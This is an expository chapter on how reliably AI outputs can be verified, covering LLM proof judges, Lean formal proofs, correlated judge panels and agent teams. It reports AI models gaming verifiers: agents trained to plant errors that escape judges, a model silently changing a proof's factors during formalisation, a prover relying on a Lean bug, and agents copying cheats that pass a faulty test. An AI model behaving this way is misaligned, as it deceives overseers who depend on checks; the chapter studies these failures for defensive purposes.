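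It also makes false alarms much more harmful as the number of checks grows. If each check accepts a correct proof 95% of the time and the checks are independent, the proof has less than a 4% chance of passing all 64. At 99%, the chance is about 53%. DeepSeek's search would hardly work if the verifier often reported nonexistent flaws, so meta-verification is useful in practice even though it doesn't target missed errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues also object to the expense, since solving one IMO problem this way can take thousands of model calls.

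### Errors that every check misses

Suppose one check has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw. If the checks are independent, all 64 will miss it only about once in 850 times. But if the model can't detect that type of flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. Repeating a check helps less the more the checks make the same errors, and in DeepSeek's search the same model wrote the proofs and performed every check.

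If 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that the model never detects, the false-acceptance rate cannot fall below 5%. On a problem where only one candidate proof in a hundred is correct, the precision ceiling is then about 17%, even if every correct proof passes. Revision could make this worse, because each round removes the errors that the checks detect and leaves the rest.

Experience with other systems suggests that the risk is real. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system for research problems whose developers first used one model as both prover and verifier, in separate calls. The verifier often missed subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, and the developers moved to a more independent check. Kirchner and colleagues' largest verifier failed to become robust, which also suggests that the risk is real.

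DeepSeek's expert grading is the best evidence that its checks work despite this. Experts accepted 20 of the 24 competition solutions in full, and all 20 had passed every check. For the other four, the generator typically identified the real problems in its own proofs. However, Shao and colleagues do not say how many wrong proofs, if any, passed all 64 checks. Even if none did, a sample of 20 correct proofs is so small that the true error rate among proofs that pass every check could be as high as about 14%.

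### Proofs with planted errors

Studies from 2026 test judges more directly, by planting errors in sound proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 solutions deserving grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No language model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53 when it was given only the problem and the solution, as in DeepSeek's setting. Adding a reference solution and marking scheme helped most models, but none reached 0.70 with ordinary prompting.

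The researchers also trained two models on artificially flawed proofs. When the larger one, Qwen3.5-27B, had the reference solution and marking scheme, training raised its agreement from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, agreement rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance. The training and test proofs came from some of the same competitions, which should have favoured the trained models. The result suggests that learning to find flaws without a reference is hard, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's verifier would fail, because this training was much simpler than DeepSeek's.

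Judges do better when they examine one step at a time. In a test in *Theoria* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 90 of 95 planted errors when it judged each step separately and 79 when it judged the whole argument at once. The arguments came from 15 fields, including mathematics, biology and economics. The result is consistent with the gain Huang, Tang and colleagues got by dividing proofs into parts.

The attacker that produced these errors had not practised against the judge. In *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* (September 2026), Shabadi, Naik and colleagues had agents practise planting convincing errors in one set of proofs, then tested what they had learned on new ones. The judges, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, had no time limit and were told to report every logical error. Practice made planted errors about 1.5 times as likely to escape GPT-5.6-sol and 3.5 times as likely to escape Claude Opus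 5.

Both judges missed more errors in recent research papers than in olympiad solutions. The largest gap was a miss rate on research-level texts nearly three times that on graduate course material of similar length. More reasoning helped only partly. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-sol still missed about half of a selection of errors it had missed before, and Claude Opus 5 missed every error in its own selection. The other company's model caught some of the errors that one judge missed, but both models missed a substantial share.

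The models tested were general-purpose, not verifiers trained on proofs, and the researchers chose the hardest errors for the tests of extra reasoning. A language model also confirmed that each planted error was real, and only a few were checked by hand. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how often verifiers miss ordinary mistakes. They are more relevant to training, where a generator has many attempts to learn which errors the verifier misses.

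### From competitions to research

A competition problem has a known, fairly short solution, and the organisers have made sure that the statement is true, but neither is guaranteed in research. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave 0 to solutions that "proved" it, while AI judges rewarded them. On another faulty problem, Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks from a solution that had correctly pointed out the fault.

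Even so, systems that check proofs in ordinary language have produced research results. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, repeatedly writes, checks and revises proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it solved six of ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished at the time. A larger study used AI screening followed by human experts to assess 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the experts classed 13 as addressed, five through apparently new solutions and eight through solutions already in the literature.

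People still made the final decision in that study, as they do elsewhere. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a research-level test in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written proofs, with two or three referees for each. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) calls checking AI-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research mathematics. Some developers translate the proof into a language that a computer can check, to avoid relying on a reader's judgement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI supplied such translations for all ten of the research results it released on 1 August 2026.

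## Proofs checked by a computer program

A formal language for proofs has rules so exact that a program can check every step. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular such language among mathematicians.

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, links to instructions for mathematicians on using a commercial AI model to check their own papers in Lean.

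### Definitions, statements and proofs

This short Lean file defines even numbers and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if there is a number k such that n = k + k. The next two lines name the theorem and state that if m and n are even, so is m + n. The rest is the proof. It takes a number a with m = a + a and a number b with n = b + b, and uses a + b as the k that makes m + n even. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, then proves the remaining equation, m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

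Lean users call such procedures tactics. A tactic doesn't have to be reliable, because it outputs a detailed proof in Lean's basic logic. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step of that proof and rejects it if the tactic made a mistake. An author can also leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, as *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows. Lean normally warns about theorems that use `sorry`.

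Authors rarely start from nothing. According to Hales, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

If the kernel has no bugs, it accepts only proofs that establish their formal statements, which is why Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as verifiers without false positives. A proof that passes is then equally trustworthy however many failed proofs the agent submitted before it.

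### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone had mistyped the definition as `∃ k, n + k = k + k`. Every number would then count as even, because k can be n itself. The kernel would still accept the same proof, word for word. The theorem would be true, but it would not be about even numbers. The Lean Language Reference warns in *Validating a Lean Proof* that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

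A misstatement can also make a theorem impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a Lean version that omits the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) points out that the statement Anthropic's model proved does require positive numbers.

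Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made the opposite mistake with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a condition that used this subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

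A formal statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous than one that is too strong. When a statement is too strong, every attempt to prove it fails and somebody eventually asks why. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, and the checker accepts the proof. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can therefore exploit this weakness to produce a false positive, however good the kernel is.

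### Checking the statement by hand

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of some switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. The task is to decide whether the switches can be set so that every rule has at least one switch in its named position. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some constant c above zero, every method takes at least about 2^(cn) steps for n switches.

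In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than cn for any c, because log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows. The Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so a reader had to check that the Lean text defined the problem and the running time correctly, and that the weaker bound still contradicted the hypothesis. Szeider checked both the day after the announcement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result and that its bound is still subexponential.

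Szeider also calculated that, with the paper's choice of settings, the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. This threshold appears in neither the paper nor the Lean statement. The theorem is true, but it gives no faster way to solve any problem that fits in a computer.

Statements about running time are unusually hard to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of combining the results of several short calculations on strings of bits. A computer can obviously do this in polynomial time, but proving it in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is very complicated.

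Another 2026 result concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The school method takes about n³. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found a method that takes n^(2.25+ε), for any ε above zero, and that the proof was released with a Lean version.

Other statements are far too long to check in a day. Xena describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the necessary definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since an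 error in one of those definitions would probably have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false, but the proof's existence would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was a simpler case, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement in November that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

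Readers also need to check that the Lean theorem is the one the paper announces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The release also shows the value of formal checking, since the three papers withdrawn by mid-November over a sign error had no Lean code.

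### What simpler human proofs add

A correct Lean proof may be of little use to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, 许 (2026) quotes Impagliazzo as calling OpenAI's first version of the ETH proof completely unreadable. Outside experts produced a clearer version before the release. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes such manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

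Within two days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs meant to be simple rather than to give the best bound. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had also appeared by the end of November.

The simpler written proofs provide a second kind of check, because checking them can go wrong in different ways from checking a Lean proof. Someone who reads a short written proof does not depend on Lean's kernel or on the definitions in a Lean file, but may overlook a faulty step that the kernel would reject. The two checks are not fully independent, since the simpler proofs build on the same discovery, but they have much less in common than repeated checks by one model.

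Understanding a proof takes more than checking its steps. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours verifying every step of a difficult manuscript, but could not give the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an OpenAI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

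Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the paper's own argument still needs ordinary peer review.

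They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a perfect general procedure, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

### Errors in the checker

A soundness bug is an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs used to be very rare. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. In July 2026 the developers of Lean 4 fixed two within a week.

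The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and it did not affect `comparator`, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof contained no `sorry` but exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain definitions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that `comparator` did not prevent this. An independently written kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar's proof exploited a different bug to get past it. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they released a fix one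 hour after they received a report.

Checking a proof with a second kernel helps less when someone searches for errors in both kernels. But kernel bugs are easier to deal with than most verifier errors, because anyone can run old proofs through the repaired kernel and see which ones fail.

Some errors lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up text.

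An author can also add assumptions, called axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The *p_ne_np* package on Reservoir advertises a "machine-verified" proof, with two axioms, that P is not equal to NP. Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. At least one must be wrong, and the question is still open. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but a person has to decide whether to accept them.

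Lean's manual classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, which is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on a Lean bug that made unfinished proofs look complete. Three cases don't show that training taught the model to seek out the bug, but a reward based on the faulty version of Lean would have reinforced proofs that relied on it.

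### Faults in formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five benchmarks that test how well AI models prove theorems in Lean. Their automatic checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 findings. Many findings are only warnings, and several versions contain the same problems, so this figure is not a count of faulty problems. But in 398 cases Lean could confirm the fault, for example with a counterexample.

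A statement is vacuous if its assumptions can never all be true. For example, the formal version of one problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence assumed that no smaller number was also a period. The smaller numbers included 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption. A theorem about sequences that don't exist is true whatever its conclusion, so a model that proves it gets credit without solving the intended problem.

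An unprovable statement lowers every model's score, because no model can solve it. One problem starts from the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and gives its solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The source had swapped x and u, and the formal version also left out the definition of u. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the equation, but the conclusion then becomes 0 = 1.

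Other formal statements require less than the original problem. One omitted the half of its problem that required finding when two quantities are equal. Automatic checks are poor at finding faults like this because the formal statement is still valid.

The scripts that run the evaluation can have loopholes too. If a problem file contains an axiom identical to the theorem, a model can cite the axiom instead of proving the theorem. A script may also allow `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result, which makes the whole compiler part of the verifier. People have used compiler bugs to "prove" false statements this way. Correcting some of the problems revealed that faults had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

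### Formal checks on ordinary answers

Most questions come without a formal statement, so a system has to translate the question and a proposed answer into one before trying to prove it. Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of 84.5% for JURY-RL, a system that does this, which means about 15 in every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. Errors in the kernel are far too rare to explain this, so nearly all the mistakes must come from the translation.

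The same system supplied rewards for training without an answer key. A model answered each question several times, and Lean checked the most common answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The results for two other models were similarly close.

Rewarding the most common answer can go badly wrong without an outside check. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Lean probably helped because a popular wrong answer usually has no proof, even if the translation into Lean is sometimes faulty. The experiment used questions with definite answers, and its success may not carry over to questions that are harder to translate.

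### Verified software

Proof checking extends naturally to programs, because they are also exact objects. Tests check a limited number of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A proof that the leap-year function follows the calendar rule for every year would have ruled out both the divisible-by-four function and the lookup table.

There is good evidence that such proofs prevent real bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), researchers at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to find more than 300 bugs in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They found no wrong translations by the formally verified part of the CompCert compiler after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

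AI could make this level of assurance much more common. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. Models have improved greatly since then and would probably score much higher now.

A proof guarantees only the properties written in its specification. An AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the new version correct. A later search found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proof. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which the specification didn't forbid. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

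When a program is written in a language other than the proof checker's, the proof may cover only a model of the program. With yamafaktory's *Formal*, an AI agent writes a Lean version of a function and proves properties of that version. The tool then compares the Lean version with the real code on a list of inputs. In its example, the proof covers every whole number, but the comparison covers only five pairs. The comparison can catch real mistakes, since programming languages differ in how they calculate, for example, the remainder when −7 is divided by 3. But it is an ordinary test, and an agent that chooses the inputs could leave out the ones that fail.

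### Guarantees about effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. This requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The strongest argument for this is that nobody has to trust the agent. If the specification and the model are right, even an agent under strong optimisation pressure, or one with harmful goals, can't produce a valid proof for an unsafe plan, which is a guarantee that no test suite or AI judge offers.

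The main objection is that the specification and the model are very hard to write. For example, engineers can prove that the software in a hospital drug pump never requests more than a set amount per hour. To prove that the pump won't harm the patient, they would need a model of the patient's body, the other drugs involved, the sensors, and the nurse who enters the dose. An error in this model is a specification gap, and an agent that searches for plans with valid proofs will tend to find plans that depend on the error.

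Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't need to describe everything. A strict limit on the dose, or on which files and networks an agent may use, rules out many harmful actions, and some useful ones, without requiring a full model of the world. Such limits are short enough for people to read carefully. A specification of harmlessness in general would be much longer, and mathematicians already struggle to check a few thousand lines of definitions, even though every term in mathematics has an exact meaning.

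## Panels of judges and teams of agents

Few tasks come with a specification exact enough for a proof checker, so developers often try to make ordinary verifiers more reliable by using several of them. A panel of judges may vote on an answer, or one agent may review another's work. How much a second verifier adds depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors, both miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same errors.

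### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

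The programs were reliable: on a million simulated inputs, six never failed and the average program failed about 700 times. However, they failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Voting still reduced failures. According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on fewer than 2.

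Programs can fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the programs, but they affected the same inputs. Suppose programmers who never spoke to each other write programs that each fail on 1% of inputs. If the failures occur at random, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If all the failures occur within a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, two programs fail together on 50 inputs in 10,000.

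Critics blamed the students' working methods, but a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion. Another study found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that cause shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent system did not prevent this, because most errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among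 three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Voting helped the students' programs more, but the comparison is rough because a few bad programs can dominate the averages.

### Nine judges worth about two

Panels of LLM judges rely on independence in the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The shop closes at six on Sundays" neither implies nor contradicts "The shop sells bread". A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

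Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with its best member, and with a simulation in which judges with the same error rates voted independently on items of similar difficulty. The table shows the share of correct verdicts. MNLI is the main collection, and SNLI is a second one of the same kind. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two replies.

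| Collection | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel did better than its average member, which was right on about 68% of the MNLI pairs. Nobody can pick out the best judge without correct labels, so a panel can still be a sensible precaution against choosing a bad one. But this panel was far less reliable than nine independent judges would have been.

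A short calculation shows how many independent judges the panel was worth. Record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right. Suppose the errors of each of k judges have variance v, and the errors of each pair have correlation r. The average of the k errors then has variance

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

because it combines k variances of v with k(k − 1) covariances of rv, all divided by k². The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

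n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The number of independent votes a panel is worth, n, equals the number of judges, k, if their average correlation, r, is 0, and equals 1 if r is 1. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so a panel with this correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 votes, however many judges it had. At the same correlation, a three-member panel like the one that checked the medical training runs would be worth about 1.7 votes, and 64 judgements, the number of checks on a DeepSeekMath-V2 proof, would be worth about 2.5.

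All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so about 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Some of these errors may come from the answer key, since people's most common answer isn't clearly right when they disagree. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for judges from the same company. The two most correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

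Kohli also tried giving more weight to more accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. At best, these methods closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Changing the judges' weights can't recover an answer that every judge missed.

### When more votes lower precision

Extra votes can also make a panel's acceptances less reliable. Precision depends on the ratio t/f, where t is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Iyengar points out that a majority vote therefore lowers precision whenever it increases f by a larger factor than it increases t.

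Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. Of the wrong answers, 30% are persuasive and fool each judge 80% of the time, and the rest fool none. A single judge therefore accepts 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of wrong answers. At least two of three judges accept a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so a majority of three accepts 0.3 × 0.896 = 26.9% of wrong answers. By the same calculation, the majority accepts 97.2% of correct answers. Going from one judge to three multiplies correct acceptances by 1.08 and false ones by 1.12, so precision falls. The table assumes that half of all answers are correct.

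| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90.0% | 24.0% | 78.9% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 26.9% | 78.3% |
| Majority of nine | 99.9% | 29.4% | 77.3% |
| All three must accept | 72.9% | 15.4% | 82.6% |

A majority vote makes the verdict that each judge usually gives more certain. A large panel will almost certainly accept an answer that fools each judge 80% of the time and reject one that does so 20% of the time. Requiring all three judges to accept works better in this example, but it rejects more than a quarter of correct answers.

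Iyengar measured the effect by having eight LLM judges assess answers from Llama-3.1-70B, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, using nine calls increased acceptances of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average stayed at about 72%. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Voting helped there, even though the questions are hard, because the typical wrong answer fooled fewer judges.

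Votes also use resources that could generate more answers. When a judge call used as many resources as a new answer, always making nine calls on GPQA gave a success rate 3.8 points below the best use of the same resources, and always making one call gave a rate 2.6 points below it. The right number of votes depends on the task, and developers need labelled examples to find it.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

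In a team of agents, a check can also fail because no agent carries it out. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The share of cases caught therefore shows how far the agents put safety ahead of the budget.

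A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results when working alone therefore don't predict how safely it will work in a team.

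Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of emergencies, where bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Each coder could complete its own part as instructed while the whole program discharged patients with sepsis.

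A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. The gap falls to 18 points after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether any discovered the harm, and to 4 after adding whether any attempted a fix. Most of the reduction comes from the last adjustment, so more testing alone might not have closed the gap.

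This evidence has weaknesses. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. Attempting a fix is also closely related to the outcome, because a successful fix raises the share of cases caught. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

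The researchers tried several remedies. Reviews by separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only partly on the sepsis task and unreliably on the recommender.

A named safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. On the sepsis task, the lead was effective with three models but gave uneven results with the other two. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote and shared with every coder. On the recommender task, this brought four of the five models within a few points of the single agent. The lead may have succeeded where reviewers failed because it could repair the whole program, while a reviewer could only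 approve one part or send it back.

### Cheats that spread through a shared record

Agents in a team can also learn from one another how to get past a verifier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. The experiments were preregistered, with the predictions and analysis fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test checked for a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they couldn't complete.

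When agents worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams, each agent could open a record showing its teammates' code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 94% figure comes from teams that produced their own records, so some of the difference could be because some problems are easier to cheat on. But the effect also appeared when Vaid planted the cheat. With GPT-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. The rates were 9% and 86% with GPT-4.1, and 17% and 58% with GPT-5.6-terra.

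Telling agents how the check worked could be enough to start the cheating. Of 68 single agents that read in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions.

An accurate reviewer did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer agent read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) also cheated. Vaid reports no comparison group of agents that saw an empty record in this experiment, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of the new cheats too, but more cheats make it more likely that one will pass.

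The record could influence agents in two ways. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and any cheat that passes the faulty test shows how to do it. The labels clearly mattered, because a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing the method also mattered. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the record might help more than labelling them, though Vaid did not test this.

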